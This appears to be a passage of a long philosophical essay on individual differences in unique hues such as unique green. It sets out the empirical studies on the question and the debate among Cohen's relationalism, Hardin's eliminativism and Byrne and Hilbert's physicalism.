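Another clue comes from comparing a person's unique hues with one another. Suppose Wy differs from Zed only in having a denser lens. This would reduce the S signal for every color, so Wy's unique blue and unique yellow should also be unusual, and in a predictable direction. More generally, if one feature of the eye caused most of the variation, people's unique hues should be strongly correlated.

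Webster and colleagues calculated how strongly people's choices of pure yellow, blue and green should correlate if everyone combined the cone signals by the same rule. They reconstructed the cone sensitivities of 49 people from an older color-matching study and worked out which colors would look pure to each. The predicted correlation was 0.99 between yellow and blue, −0.93 between yellow and green, and −0.97 between blue and green. The correlations they measured were −0.24, −0.22 and −0.12, respectively, and none was statistically significant. The predicted spread was also wrong, at least for red, which varied over 20 degrees instead of the predicted 2.

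They also considered the possibility that everyone learns the pure hues from the same natural surfaces, and that people with different eyes then disagree only about artificial colors on a screen. If so, people's choices for each hue should have spanned about 7 degrees, much less than the measured ranges, and their choices for yellow and blue should again have been almost perfectly correlated.

Inconsistent answers weaken any measured correlation, but not by enough to explain these results. Given the retest figures above, a true correlation of −0.97 between blue and green would be measured as about −0.60, and one of 0.99 between yellow and blue as about 0.87. Webster and colleagues concede that they could have missed weak correlations, but a common cause that produced only weak correlations would explain little of the variation.

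Malkoc and colleagues found the same independence, and it extended to binary hues. People's choices for a binary hue could not be closely predicted from their choices for its two components. Orange had a correlation of 0.45 with yellow, the highest for any two hues, but was unrelated to red. If orange were simply red and yellow together, people with an unusual red and an unusual yellow should also have an unusual orange. In a separate experiment on lightness with 53 students, those who chose a lighter example of one color tended to choose lighter examples of others. This kind of experiment can therefore reveal a tendency common to several colors, which makes the absence of one for hue more convincing.

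*Factor analysis* is a statistical technique for finding a small number of separate influences that would account for a set of correlations. Emery and colleagues applied it to hue scaling and found seven factors, which together accounted for 77.4 percent of the variance. Each affected only a narrow range of neighboring hues, and the amounts of red that people saw in orange, in red and in purple depended on separate factors. If hue scaling depended on one red-green process and one blue-yellow process, people should differ mainly in those two, and someone who saw extra red in orange should also see extra red in purple. The seven factors are surprising because the observers could describe the colors only in terms of red, green, blue and yellow.

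An analysis of 36 colors and only 26 people is a weak basis for counting factors. However, the 2005 hue-scaling data gave eight equally narrow factors with 58 people, so the narrowness seems well supported even if the exact number isn't. It is less clear what the factors are. When Emery and colleagues simulated observers who varied in plausible ways within the standard opponent model, they got a few broad factors. A model with four separate hue processes came closer to the real pattern, but only if each process could vary independently on either side of its peak. Emery and Webster suggest that people may learn each color category separately, so that a person's idea of orange develops more or less independently of their idea of red.

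If these results are right, no single adjustment, such as a tinted lens, would make Wy's colors agree with Zed's. *Seeing through another's eyes* (2024) describes a procedure for adjusting pictures to suit different observers. It relies on measurements of how colors look to people, because differences in the eye do not predict how colors look. Even this procedure may not make people name colors the same way. When Simoncelli and colleagues used a similar method to align their observers' pure and balanced hues, the observers agreed no better about what to call other colors.

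### Is unique green well defined?

The experiments described so far depend on observers knowing what to look for. Logvinenko and Geithner (2015), in *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, asked 173 inexperienced people to pick out the Munsell papers that had a unique hue. On the usual theory, they should have picked four. Only 55 (32 percent) did so, and the others picked anything from none to nine. Logvinenko and Geithner think the instruction is ambiguous because people have no clear criterion for when a hue contains no other.

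Logvinenko and Geithner also tried a method that avoids the instruction. Observers judged whether two colors had a hue in common, without naming it. The researchers then worked out the unique hues from the pattern of answers, without assuming how many there were. The results generally supported the traditional four, so there may well be four unique hues that untrained people find difficult to pick out on request. Most other experiments conceal this difficulty, because an observer who has to answer "too blue" or "too yellow" already knows which hue to look for and what it must not contain.

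The choice of stimuli also matters. *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* reports that people's choices of all four unique hues shifted toward the more saturated colors in the set. A color's purity of hue shouldn't depend on how vivid its neighbors are. Some people may have chosen the most vivid green instead of the purest one, which they were asked for.

Bosten and Lawrance-Owen also found that pure hues were no easier to find than balanced mixtures, though one would expect them to be, as it is easier to tell when a glass is empty than when it is half full. The average retest correlation was 0.62 for pure, or "unique", hues and 0.605 for mixed, or "binary", ones. After allowing for how finely people discriminate in different parts of the color circle, they found that people chose orange more consistently than expected and red less consistently. A second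 experiment, with 58 people in San Diego and a different scaling of the colors, gave much the same result.

Mollon and Jordan have a more general worry, based on a distinction that the physiologist Giles Brindley drew in 1960. If someone reports that two lights look the same, we can interpret the report by assuming only that lights that send identical signals to the brain cause identical sensations. We have no comparable principle for inferring what is going on in the brain when someone reports that a light looks pure green. Physiologists have looked for cells that respond as the red-green and yellow-blue processes should, but have found only a few.

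These doubts count more against the idea that unique hues are special than against the claim that people differ. If pure green is no more special than balanced orange, Wy and Zed can disagree about orange instead, and Malkoc and colleagues' results suggest they would disagree about as much. It would matter more if Wy and Zed saw the chip the same way but had different standards for what counts as having no yellow in it. Retesting can't rule this out, since a person's standard may be as stable as their vision.

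Color matches don't depend on what an observer is willing to call pure, because the observer only has to say whether two lights look the same. Normal observers differ about matches too, so at least some of the variation must be in what they see. But differences in matching come largely from differences in the lens, the retinal pigment and the cones, and these explain very little of the variation in unique hues. So differences in matching don't show how much of the disagreement over unique green comes from how the lights look to people and how much comes from what they are willing to call pure.

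## The argument from variation and Hardin's answer that nothing is colored

Some of the disagreement over unique green may come from different standards of purity, but normal observers also differ in how they see the same surface in the same light. Some philosophers conclude that colors are relations to perceivers, so Wy and Zed can both be right about the chip. Others conclude that the chip has no color, so both are wrong.

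Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, defends the *variation argument*, which runs from differences between perceivers to the conclusion that colors are relations to perceivers. Applied to Wy and Zed, it has six steps:

1. The chip looks unique green to Zed and slightly yellowish to Wy, though both are normal observers and see it in the same light.
2. Both of them see its color correctly, or only one of them does, or neither does.
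3. Nothing makes one observer's perception correct at the expense of the other's.
4. So either both are right or neither is.
5. They are not both wrong, so both are right.
6. Colors are relations to perceivers, because this best explains how both can be right.

Only step 1 is empirical. Byrne and Hilbert reject the argument but say this step is not in doubt. Step 2 lists the possibilities and assumes that when the chip looks a certain way to Zed, Zed's experience represents the chip as having a certain color and can therefore be right or wrong. A few philosophers deny this, but Cohen and his main opponents accept it. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3.

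The remaining steps are matters of judgment, and Cohen describes them as two non-deductive inferences. The first goes from the facts about variation to the view that both observers are right. He thinks this view avoids both an arbitrary choice between the observers and excessive skepticism. The second is an inference to the best explanation, from that view to relationalism.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, the *symmetry premise*. The premise is that nothing makes Wy correct rather than Zed, or Zed rather than Wy, which is a stronger claim than that we can't know who is correct. When a coin lies under a cup, nobody can see whether it is heads or tails, but the way it lies makes one answer correct. Cohen argues that nothing does this for Wy or Zed, because any physical or psychological fact in favor of one has a counterpart in favor of the other. For example, light from the chip reaches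 Zed's cones, which send signals through a healthy nervous system, and the same is true of Wy.

Cohen can't prove that nothing favors one perceiver's color experience over another's. His evidence is that people have looked for such a thing for several hundred years without success. This is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on whether they looked in the right places.

### Pigeons and backgrounds

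The argument also applies to perceivers of different species. In *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*, Cohen compares a person with a pigeon. A person can match any light with a mixture of three suitable lights, but a pigeon needs four. Some pairs of surfaces therefore match for us but not for the pigeon, so at least one surface in each pair must look different to the pigeon than it does to us. Cohen doubts that anything could make our perception correct and the pigeon's incorrect.

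Byrne and Hilbert have a plausible answer to this version. Every surface has many types of reflectance at once, and different species may detect different ones. Goldfish and humans can then see different colors in the same surface without either being wrong. This answer is harder to apply to Wy and Zed, because it seems that a surface can't be both free of yellow and slightly yellowish.

Cohen illustrates variation within one person with two identical strips, one on a yellowish background and the other on a greenish one. Most people see the strip on the yellowish background as lighter and greener. *Into the Rabbit Hole* gives a similar example, in which two squares reflect light alike but most observers say the left one is darker. A defect in one person's eyes can't explain these differences, because the same person sees both strips or both squares. According to *A Relationalist’s Guide to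 Error About Color*, a change of lighting or viewing distance can also stop a chip from looking unique green to someone, even when the conditions before and after the change are well within the normal range.

Cohen thinks these cases strengthen one another. If you favor Zed over Wy arbitrarily, you will probably have to favor people over pigeons and one background over another arbitrarily too, and each choice makes your position less plausible. But some of the choices may not be arbitrary. Byrne and Hilbert point out that the visual system probably uses light from the whole scene to estimate a surface's reflectance, so it works less well when we see the surface alone against black. This is a reason to prefer a varied scene to an empty one, but not to prefer one ordinary background to another.

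### Three ways to break the tie

One proposal is that the most common perception is the correct one. Hurvich and colleagues tested 50 observers, and no light looked unique green to a majority of them. The most popular light, at 503 nanometers, was chosen by 15 people, while 12 chose 507. Under this proposal, the 12 are wrong. But if four more people joined the group and chose 507, the 12 would be right and the 15 would be wrong, even though neither the lights nor anyone's eyes had changed.

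The most common way of seeing a surface's color can also depend on facts unrelated to the surface. In a color-matching study that Byrne and Hilbert describe, 50 men fell into two broad groups, and researchers traced the difference to two versions of the gene for the L pigment. If one group is larger, this shows that its version of the gene is more common, but hardly that the men who have it see colors correctly.

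Even near-unanimity wouldn't be enough, as McGinn's Martians suggest. In a commentary published with Byrne and Hilbert's article, the philosopher Edward Averill gives a more realistic example. If people's M cones became less sensitive than ours to light between 540 and 600 nanometers, gold jewelry would look red to them, and they would agree about this as widely as we agree that it looks yellow.

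A majority can still be good evidence. If a hundred people estimate the length of a table, the most common estimate may well be close, but the table would have the same length if they had all guessed badly. Byrne and Hilbert treat the majority's view of a Munsell chip as evidence of the chip's color, not as what gives it that color. Developers who keep only the majority label from several annotators can defend doing so in the same way, but only if one answer is better and the annotators are trying to identify it.

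Another proposal is to trust whoever passes a screening test. In the Farnsworth-Munsell test, people arrange colored caps in order of hue. This measures whether they can tell similar hues apart, and Wy and Zed both pass. Someone who saw every hue shifted a little way around the color circle could put the caps in the same order.

Zed might do better than Wy on a harder test, but this would only show that Zed sees finer differences. Zed could still be wrong about which chip is unique green, just as a clock with a second hand can be ten minutes fast. We could instead fail everyone who doesn't choose a particular chip as unique green, but we would have to know which chip was the right one before we could write the test.

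The last of the three is the CIE 1931 Standard Observer, a fixed table of average color-matching responses that industry uses in place of any real person. One can use the table to calculate three numbers for any surface under a given light, and two surfaces match if their numbers are the same. But the table doesn't specify which numbers correspond to unique green. Someone would have to ask people which surfaces look unique green to them, and they would disagree as before.

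It wouldn't help either to ask whether Wy or Zed matches colors more like the standard observer. Differences in matching explain very little of the variation in unique hues, so two people could both agree with the table about every match and still choose different chips. And if Wy's matches are closer to the table, Wy is more typical of the people whose responses went into it, so favoring Wy for that reason would be another appeal to what is common.

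Cohen also considers an appeal to evolution, which he finds in the philosopher Michael Tye's work. On this view, the correct perception may be the most adaptive one, or the one that arises in the conditions in which our visual system evolved. Cohen grants that this might favor daylight over night, but it doesn't single out one kind of daylight, one distance or one background, because our ancestors saw things in many of each. Byrne and Hilbert themselves say that small errors about color usually have no practical consequences, which makes it unlikely that natural selection favored either Wy's unique green or Zed's over the other.

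Another suggestion is that we are stuck only because we can't check color with a second sense, as we can check shape by touch. Cohen replies that people might differ in the second sense too. If they all found the chip purple by this sense, we would have a third opinion and no reason to prefer it. If they agreed with Zed, we could imagine another sense that agreed with Wy. This reply seems a little hasty, because touch does help with shape. But shapes also affect other things, as a key's shape affects a lock, and an extra sense wouldn't give colors effects of this kind.

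Byrne and Hilbert agree that neither a majority nor the standard observer can settle who is right about the chip's color. But they point out that Cohen's main candidates for settling it are all attempts to identify the normal observer. On their own view, the chip's color determines who is right, regardless of who is normal. So the failure of Cohen's candidates supports the symmetry premise but doesn't establish it.

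### Hardin's case

C. L. Hardin, who devised the example of the Munsell chips, thinks neither observer is right. In *Color for Philosophers* (1988), he argues against two leading proposals, that colors are dispositions to look a certain way to normal observers in standard conditions and that they are physical properties.

Hardin objects to the view that colors are dispositions, arguing that there is no principled way to specify the observers or the conditions. If you and your colleague choose different chips, he says, the question of which is unique green "can be answered only by convention". We might decree that it is the chip most people choose, but we could decide otherwise. The conditions in his example, daylight from the north and a dark gray background, are also a choice. In a commentary on Byrne and Hilbert's article, he says that people who work with color choose a background to suit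 their purposes and materials, and that none of them looks for the one that shows the true colors of Munsell chips. If you want paint for a white kitchen, for example, it makes sense to look at the samples against white. A chip has one disposition to look a certain way to certain people against white and another against gray, but nothing singles out either as its color.

Ross, who defends physicalism, describes Hardin as demanding that physics specify an object's true color without reference to our interests. Ross replies that this account of true color is mistaken, and that a physicalist can characterize true color by favored conditions for perceiving it. This might help with the strips on different backgrounds, if we had a good reason to favor one background, but it doesn't help with Wy and Zed, who are looking at the chip in the same conditions.

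Hardin's argument against identifying colors with physical properties is based on the difference between unique and binary hues. A yellow can have no red or green in it, but every orange has some red and some yellow in it. If yellow and orange are two physical properties, Hardin argues, it must be possible to explain in purely physical terms, without mentioning how anything looks, why one has a pure form and the other does not.

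Nobody has found such a difference. Light of a single wavelength near 600 nanometers is physically simple but looks orange, which is a mixed hue, while a mixture of red and green lights can look pure yellow. The reflectance of a typical purple surface is not in any obvious sense a blend of a red surface's reflectance and a blue one's. Hardin says that the division into unique and binary hues "corresponds to no known physical structure lying outside of nervous systems" that helps to cause our perception of color. In an earlier essay, available from the MIT Open Learning Library, he says that a theory that doesn't account for this division may be a theory of how we discriminate wavelengths, but it isn't a theory of color.

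This argument depends on the claim that unique hues are special. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen found that people chose unique hues no more consistently than balanced mixtures. If the division between unique hues and mixtures comes partly from how we learn to describe colors, then physical properties may not have to reproduce it. Byrne and Hilbert accept the division but explain it by how vision represents colors.

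To get from these arguments to *eliminativism*, the view that no physical object is colored, Hardin needs a reason to think that colors aren't some further kind of property. The usual reason is that a tomato's reflectance, the fine structure of its surface and its power to affect us already explain why it looks red. If redness is none of these, it plays no part in causing our experience, and we have no reason to believe that the tomato has it. Byrne and Hilbert object that this begs the question against anyone who thinks that redness *is* a type of reflectance. Hardin's case therefore depends heavily on his argument about unique and binary hues.

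The disagreement over unique green may cast doubt on all colors, not only exact shades, even though Wy and Zed agree that tomatoes are red. A red thing presumably has to be some particular shade of red, so if a tomato has no particular shade, it is hard to see how it can be red. Byrne and Hilbert accept that if neither observer is right about unique green, the natural conclusion is that nothing has any color. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a tomato's color could be real but inexact, as the width of a cloud is. In that case, some chips would be green although none was unique green.

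### Are colors in the mind?

Many color scientists say that objects have no color because color is in the brain or the mind. The psychologist Stephen Palmer, for example, calls color a property of our visual experiences and not of the objects we look at. Byrne and Hilbert take remarks like this to express *projectivism*, the view that colors belong to experiences, or to something else in the mind or brain, and that we mistake them for properties of objects. On this view, Zed's experience is unique green and Wy's is slightly yellowish, and their only mistake is to attribute these colors to the chip.

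Hardin's view is a plain error theory, on which nothing is colored, not even experiences. Byrne and Hilbert compare it to the ordinary view that there are no witches. A projectivist about witches would instead say that witches exist but that we wrongly think they are women.

They argue that projectivism is the weaker of the two, because it needs something in us to have the colors that objects lack. The brain state of someone looking at a tomato isn't red. Some philosophers have instead proposed *sense data*, mental objects that really have the colors we seem to see. If you stare at a green circle for a minute and then look at a white wall, you seem to see a red circle. Nothing on the wall or in your brain is red and circular, so these philosophers conclude that something in your mind is. Byrne and Hilbert say that you are under an illusion and there is no red circle anywhere. An experience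 can represent something red without being red, just as the word "red" printed in black ink can stand for redness. This seems right, and it means that an eliminativist loses little by giving up colored experiences.

### What color words are for

Cohen rejects the answer that both observers are wrong because he finds it too skeptical. People still differ however much we improve the light and the viewing conditions, so if both observers are wrong here, it is doubtful that anyone ever sees a color correctly. In his commentary on Byrne and Hilbert's article, he calls eliminativism a position of last resort. He cites a 1762 letter in which David Hume says that hardly any philosophical claim seems more paradoxical to ordinary people than the claim that snow is neither cold nor white.

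Byrne and Hilbert add that if eliminativism is correct, it is mysterious why we and many other animals evolved to see properties that nothing has. This may be less mysterious than they suggest, because a monkey to which ripe fruit looks red and leaves look green can find the fruit even if neither has any color, as long as the two keep looking different.

The same is true of color words. Byrne and Hilbert quote a textbook by the psychologists Robert Sekuler and Randolph Blake, which says that it is strictly incorrect to call a sweater red, and that we should say instead that in daylight it can evoke a sensation most humans call "red". The sweater's power to do this is a good substitute for redness, and if Hardin is right, it makes the word useful. When you ask for the red tomatoes, you will get the ripe ones as long as the tomatoes that look red to you also look red to whoever is serving you.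 On Hardin's view, none of the tomatoes is strictly red, but it would be very inconvenient if everyone refused to call them red.

This works less well for "unique green", because the chips that look unique green to Zed are not the ones that look unique green to Wy. If they need to use the term together, they will have to agree on a chip. A paint company might settle on the chip that most customers choose, and a printer might have reasons to settle on another.

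Byrne and Hilbert think Hardin confuses this decision with a question of fact. How the chip looks to Zed depends on the chip and on Zed's visual system, and whether it is as it looks depends on the chip. Convention settles only how to use the words "unique green". If there are no witches, a village can still agree to call someone a witch, but that does not make her one. Since Hardin holds that nothing is colored, he should have said that neither chip is unique green and that this is a plain fact. The complaint seems fair, but it applies to how Hardin answers his question and does not count against his eliminativism.

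In his commentary, Hardin argues that it makes no sense to call one observer's perception of hue more accurate than another's. We can test how well people distinguish wavelengths because we can measure wavelengths independently, but we have no independent way to measure hue. Even one person's balance between red and green, or yellow and blue, shifts with the brightness, size and duration of what they see. He says we can measure only how far people agree. He doesn't address the point about convention.

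Byrne and Hilbert are willing to accept that a chip may be unique green even though nobody can know it. Hardin compares this to belief in the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. When the Michelson-Morley experiment failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, physicists could have said that the motion was real but unknowable. They gave up the ether instead, and Hardin suggests doing the same with the colors of objects.

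Byrne and Hilbert reply that the ether theory, together with some plausible assumptions, predicted a result that the experiment did not produce. Their own theory predicts that some things are unique green, and no experiment has shown otherwise. They seem to be right about this difference. But an unrefuted theory can still add nothing to our explanations. The chip's reflectance and the two observers' nervous systems are enough to explain everything that Wy and Zed say about the chip. A further fact about who is right would explain nothing more, unless being unique green simply is having a certain type of reflectance.

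## Byrne and Hilbert's answer that at most one observer is right

Byrne and Hilbert think that every surface color, including unique green, is a type of reflectance, which a surface has regardless of who is looking. This is a form of *physicalism* about color, the view that colors are physical properties of objects. They also think that nothing can be both unique green and slightly yellowish, so at most one of Wy and Zed sees the chip correctly. Both could be wrong, since the chip might be slightly bluish.

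### Why reflectance?

Byrne and Hilbert arrive at reflectance by asking what color vision could be detecting. When you look at a banana, the banana looks yellow, not the lamp or the light in between, so its color should be a property of its surface. Given color constancy, the banana should also keep its color when the light changes, at least if we often see colors correctly. The visual system must also be able to recover the property, at least roughly, from the responses of three kinds of cone. Reflectance meets all these conditions. Hardin would deny that we often see colors correctly, so this argument gives a reason to choose reflectance if objects are colored, but doesn't prove that they are.

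A single reflectance is too specific to be a color. A plum and a purple shirt usually have different reflectances, so purple has to be a type, or set, of reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert say the same about exact shades, which accounts for metamers, the surfaces that match although their reflectances differ. Two such surfaces can both belong to the type that is a certain shade of green, just as two suitcases with different contents can both weigh 20 kilograms.

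The color scientist Michael Brill objected that metamers match only under some lights, so sorting reflectances by which ones match gives different types under different lights, and preferring one light seems arbitrary. Byrne and Hilbert (2003) reply in *Color realism redux* that vision represents two surfaces as having the same type whenever they look exactly the same color. They admit that they can't say precisely which type each experience represents, but add that their critics can't identify the properties that experiences represent either. They regard this as basically the same problem as the one about Wy and Zed.

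Byrne and Hilbert also answer the objection that a tomato looks red but doesn't look as if it has any particular type of reflectance. They reply that a person can see redness without recognizing it as a type of reflectance, just as a man called Gottlob can believe that the morning star is visible without believing that Venus is. The morning star is Venus, but Gottlob thinks of the planet in two different ways.

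### Lamps and filters

A red traffic light can look the same color as a tomato, even though reflected light isn't what makes it look red. Byrne and Hilbert therefore want a single property that both can have. They call it *productance*, a surface's disposition to produce a certain proportion of the light that falls on it, whether by reflecting, emitting or transmitting light.

Suppose light of one wavelength falls on a lamp with intensity *i*. The lamp reflects a fraction *r* of it and also emits light of its own with intensity *e*. Its productance at that wavelength is

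(*ri* + *e*) / *i*

If *r* is 0.5 and *e* is 30, the productance is 0.8 when *i* is 100 and 3.5 when *i* is 10. Productance can exceed 1 because a lamp can send out more light than it receives. A tomato emits nothing, so *e* is 0 and its productance is *r*, however bright the light is.

A lamp's color does not change with the lighting, because the lamp has both productances all the time, one relative to the bright light and the other relative to the dim one. Similarly, a car that uses more fuel in town than on the highway still has that property when it is parked. Some critics thought that a firefly in total darkness would have no productance and so no color. Byrne and Hilbert reply that it has the same productances in the dark as anywhere else.

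Amber sunglasses get their color mostly from the light that passes through them. To measure their productance, one imagines light falling on both sides, so that the transmitted light counts too. One can treat a glass of beer as a stack of such filters.

The theory has some odd results. Byrne and Hilbert say that a movie screen only appears to change color during a film, and that the audience, for the most part, correctly sees the color of the light source reflected in it. This may be less odd than it sounds, since few people think the screen itself turns blue when the film shows the sea. In any case, a Munsell chip emits no light, so reflectance is enough for the case of Wy and Zed.

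### Hue magnitudes

Hardin objected that nothing in the physics of surfaces corresponds to the difference between a unique hue, such as red, and a mixture, such as orange. Byrne and Hilbert try to explain the difference by how experience represents colors. People say that one chip has more blue in it than another, and in hue-scaling experiments they give the amounts as percentages. This is puzzling if blue is simply a property, because a thing either has a property or lacks it.

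Their solution is that we see objects as having amounts of four quantities, the *hue magnitudes* R, Y, G and B. They compare these to the height and width of a rectangle. If you know that one rectangle's height is 25 percent of its height and width combined, and another's is 20 percent, you know how their shapes differ without knowing how large either is. Similarly, a tomato may look to you as if R made up 80 percent of its total hue and Y the other 20 percent.

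To show that these magnitudes could be physical, they use the textbook rules for combining cone signals. L, M and S are the degrees to which light reflected from the surface would stimulate the three kinds of cone if the surface were lit with equal energy at every wavelength. In an invented example, L = 6, M = 4 and S = 9.5.

1. L − M = 2. The result is positive, so the surface has an R of 2 and no G.
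2. (L + M) − S = 0.5. This is positive too, so it has a Y of 0.5 and no B.
3. The total hue is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.
4. R is 2/2.5, or 80 percent, and Y is 0.5/2.5, or 20 percent.

The surface is a yellowish red. A second observer's visual system gives the S signal about 5 percent more weight, multiplying it by 10/9.5. For this observer S counts as 10, so (L + M) − S is 0 and there is no yellow component. R is still 2, which is now 100 percent of the total, so the same surface in the same light looks unique red.

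The proposal lets Byrne and Hilbert answer Hardin. To see something as orange is to see it as having R and Y in roughly equal proportions, so every orange looks as if it has both, while a red can look as if its hue is all R. Purple looks more like blue than like green because everything that looks blue or purple looks as if it has some B, but not everything that looks green does. The magnitudes are physical because what light a surface would reflect is a physical fact about it.

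However, several critics pointed out that people's unique hues don't fall where the textbook rules put them. Byrne and Hilbert answer that they meant the rules as an illustration, not a definition. They say an object's hue magnitudes don't depend on human cones, or even on whether anyone exists to see it. This is a fair reply to Hardin, who doubted that any physical property could have the right structure, but it leaves open which physical properties the hue magnitudes are.

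When the two observers differ, the surface has some Y by the first observer's rule and none by the second's. Both rules sort reflectances into real types, and the surface belongs to a type under each. A physicist could tell the observers everything about the surface's reflectance without telling them which rule measures yellowness.

### Common mistakes and unknowable colors

If at most one observer is right whenever two disagree, mistakes must be very common. If only one of the lights that Hurvich and colleagues used was unique green, at least 35 of their 50 observers were wrong.

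Byrne and Hilbert accept this, because the mistakes are small. Wy and Zed both see that the chip is green. At least one of them is wrong, but only about its exact shade. We can also know colors fairly precisely. In their 2017 article, Byrne and Hilbert say we know that peas are yellowish green and that lemons are close to unique yellow. But we may never know whether a particular lemon is exactly unique yellow.

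They argue that we make the same sort of mistake about space. In *aniseikonia*, which affects an estimated 3 to 5 percent of people, the image in one eye differs in size or shape from the image in the other. This distorts perceived distance, so a surface directly facing the person can look slightly turned. Many other minor defects of spatial vision are common, so people rarely see the exact spatial properties of things, but nobody concludes that things lack spatial properties.

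The comparison shows that widespread error is not absurd. It is less helpful against Cohen, because we can measure the angle of a wall and explain why someone with aniseikonia gets it wrong. We can also explain, at least in outline, why Wy and Zed see the chip differently, but that explanation does not identify either of them as mistaken.

Byrne and Hilbert also argue that we should expect small errors. They describe an imaginary animal whose senses detect a range of similar properties. The signals it receives don't fully determine which property is present, so it sometimes mistakes one property for a similar one. Individual animals differ a little in the mistakes they make, and the mistakes rarely matter to their survival. The animal sounds realistic, and human color vision may well be like this. But the description assumes that there are properties for the animal's senses to get right or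 wrong, and Cohen doubts that there is any such property in the case of Wy and Zed.

Because normal observers disagree about unique green, Zed can't reasonably believe that the chip is unique green just because it looks that way. The same is true of Wy and everyone else, so there may be a fact about which chip is unique green that nobody can know. The philosopher Berit Brogaard asked how we could then learn what color words mean. Byrne and Hilbert reply that people learn "unique yellow" by learning that it means a yellow with no red or green in it, rather than from samples. People can understand this description without being sure that any lemon fits it.

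They do not extend this doubt to ordinary colors. Averill had imagined people with different M cones, to whom gold looks red, and asked how we know that we are right to call it yellow. Byrne and Hilbert reply that knowledge doesn't require ruling out remote possibilities. You can know where your car is without proving that nobody has moved it. This reply wouldn't work for unique green, because many real people disagree with Zed. So Byrne and Hilbert can consistently claim that we know gold is yellow while admitting that we don't know which chip is unique green.

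Byrne and Hilbert argue that we may have good reason to believe some chips are unique green even if we can't identify any of them. Similarly, we could have enough evidence that someone murdered Professor Plum without having enough against any particular suspect. In his commentary on their article, Cohen objects that we have independent reasons to believe in the murder, since Plum is lying in the ballroom with a knife in his back. We also understand how a murderer could leave no trace. Cohen sees nothing comparable that would lead us to expect a hidden fact about a chip's color.

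Byrne and Hilbert think there is something comparable. The chips can be arranged in a row from bluish green to yellowish green, each a little less blue or a little more yellow than the one before. The smaller the steps, the more likely it is that one chip is neither bluish nor yellowish.

This is a good argument if blueness and yellowness are the same for everyone, but Cohen denies that they are. If a row of baths runs in small enough steps from one that everybody finds too cold to one that everybody finds too hot, each person will find a bath that is just right, but there needn't be one that is just right for everyone. Similarly, Wy and Zed can each find a unique green chip in the row of chips, but that gives us no reason to think that a chip could be unique green apart from how it looks to one of them.

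Even if there is a hidden fact, it has little practical use. If one score for the necklace reply were correct but nobody could ever find out which, a developer would need other grounds for deciding whose ratings to use.

### What makes one observer right?

Suppose that Zed is right about the chip and Wy is wrong. Cohen asks what makes this so. Byrne (2006), in *Comments*, finds the explanation "extremely *easy* to imagine". Applied to our chip, it has three parts:

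1. Zed's experience represents the chip as unique green.
2. Wy's experience represents it as slightly yellowish.
3. The chip is unique green, and not slightly yellowish.

None of the three statements seems mysterious. Wy and Zed are in different brain states, so it is no surprise that they represent the chip differently, and the chip is an ordinary object that interacts with light. If all three are true, Zed is right and Wy is wrong.

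Cohen had anticipated an answer like this. He says that it only explains what it is for an experience to be correct, namely that it represents the world as being a certain way and the world is that way. He wanted to know what makes Zed's experience correct and Wy's incorrect, and he thinks the answer only restates that question. Byrne and Hilbert insist that it answers the question. They say that if something is wrong with the idea that a chip has one exact shade and looks to some people to have another, Cohen should give an argument for that.

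Byrne suspects that Cohen thinks of color as something like humor. If Pam finds a joke funny and Sam does not, Cohen says, we say that the joke is humorous to Pam but not to Sam, rather than that one of them has missed a hidden fact. He contrasts this with a case where one thermometer reads 70 degrees Fahrenheit and another does not, and there is a fact about which of them, if either, is right. Byrne objects that comparing color to humor in this way assumes what Cohen was trying to prove, which is that normal observers in normal conditions can't be wrong about color.

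Cohen isn't assuming what he wants to prove, as Byrne claims, because he doesn't rely only on the comparison with jokes. He also has evidence, which may be weak, that centuries of searching have turned up nothing to favor one observer, though he grants that one observer might still be right. If the comparison were his whole argument, Byrne would be right, since anyone who thinks that color is more like temperature can reject it.

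Cohen's complaint seems partly right too. "It reads 70 and the room is at 70 degrees" explains why a thermometer's reading is correct, because we can say what makes a room 70 degrees without relying on that thermometer. When a surface looks yellowish red to one observer and unique red to another, we can likewise say that the first is right because the surface is yellowish red. On Byrne and Hilbert's view that is true, supposing the surface is yellowish red. But both observers can accept every measurement of its reflectance, and we still haven't explained why yellowish red is a type that includes this surface rather than one of the slightly different types that leave it out.

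A physicalist might hope that a theory of how experiences come to represent things will explain this. Byrne and Michael Tye argue that color vision is so complicated and poorly understood that we shouldn't read much into our present inability to say who is right. Cohen doubts that more knowledge would help. Even if we knew every step between the chip and Zed's experience, we could know the same about Wy's, and we would then have to choose between two complete explanations. He also thinks that a theory that implied that Zed is right would be as controversial as that claim itself, because nothing that could count as evidence for the theory favors Zed.

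This last point may be too strong. Suppose a theory explained very well why someone who sees a horse on a dark night and thinks it's a cow is mistaken, and worked equally well for shapes and temperatures. If it also implied that Zed was right about the chip, we would have some independent reason to think Zed was right. But no such theory exists, and Byrne and Hilbert say they find none of the current ones convincing.

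A successful theory might also imply that Wy's and Zed's experiences represent different types of reflectance, and that the chip has both. Byrne and Hilbert already say something like this about humans and goldfish, and they accept that a surface has many colors. They acknowledge that a physicalist could treat Wy and Zed the same way, but they reject the idea, partly because they don't think that widespread small errors need explaining away. So physicalism alone doesn't imply that at most one observer is right. Byrne and Hilbert also need the assumption, which they grant without argument, that nothing can be both unique green and slightly yellowish or bluish.

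Cohen calls the imagined second sense for color "color shmision", and points out that we can't just stipulate that it would reveal the true colors of things, since relationalists deny that things have colors of that kind. If its results never matched those of sight, we might even doubt that it was detecting colors at all. These are good objections to the idea that the second sense would *make* Zed right, but Byrne and Hilbert need it only as an example of a test that we lack.

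### Can both be right about an objective color?

Mario Gómez-Torrente tries to avoid choosing between Wy and Zed while keeping colors objective. In *A new argument from interpersonal variation to subjectivism about color*, Hansen (2017) explains Gómez-Torrente's account by comparing color words with "hot". Suppose Wy calls water hot only when it reaches 40 degrees Celsius, while Zed calls it hot from 35. If the water is at 35 degrees, Zed can truly say it is hot and Wy can truly say it isn't. Their habits and intentions determine which temperature each means by "hot", but whether the water has reached that temperature is a fact about the water.

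Gómez-Torrente thinks "green" works the same way. There is an objective scale of hue, perhaps based on wavelength, and Wy and Zed draw the boundaries between blue, green and yellow at different places on it. When Zed calls the chip unique green and Wy denies it, both are right, and neither is talking about anyone's experience.

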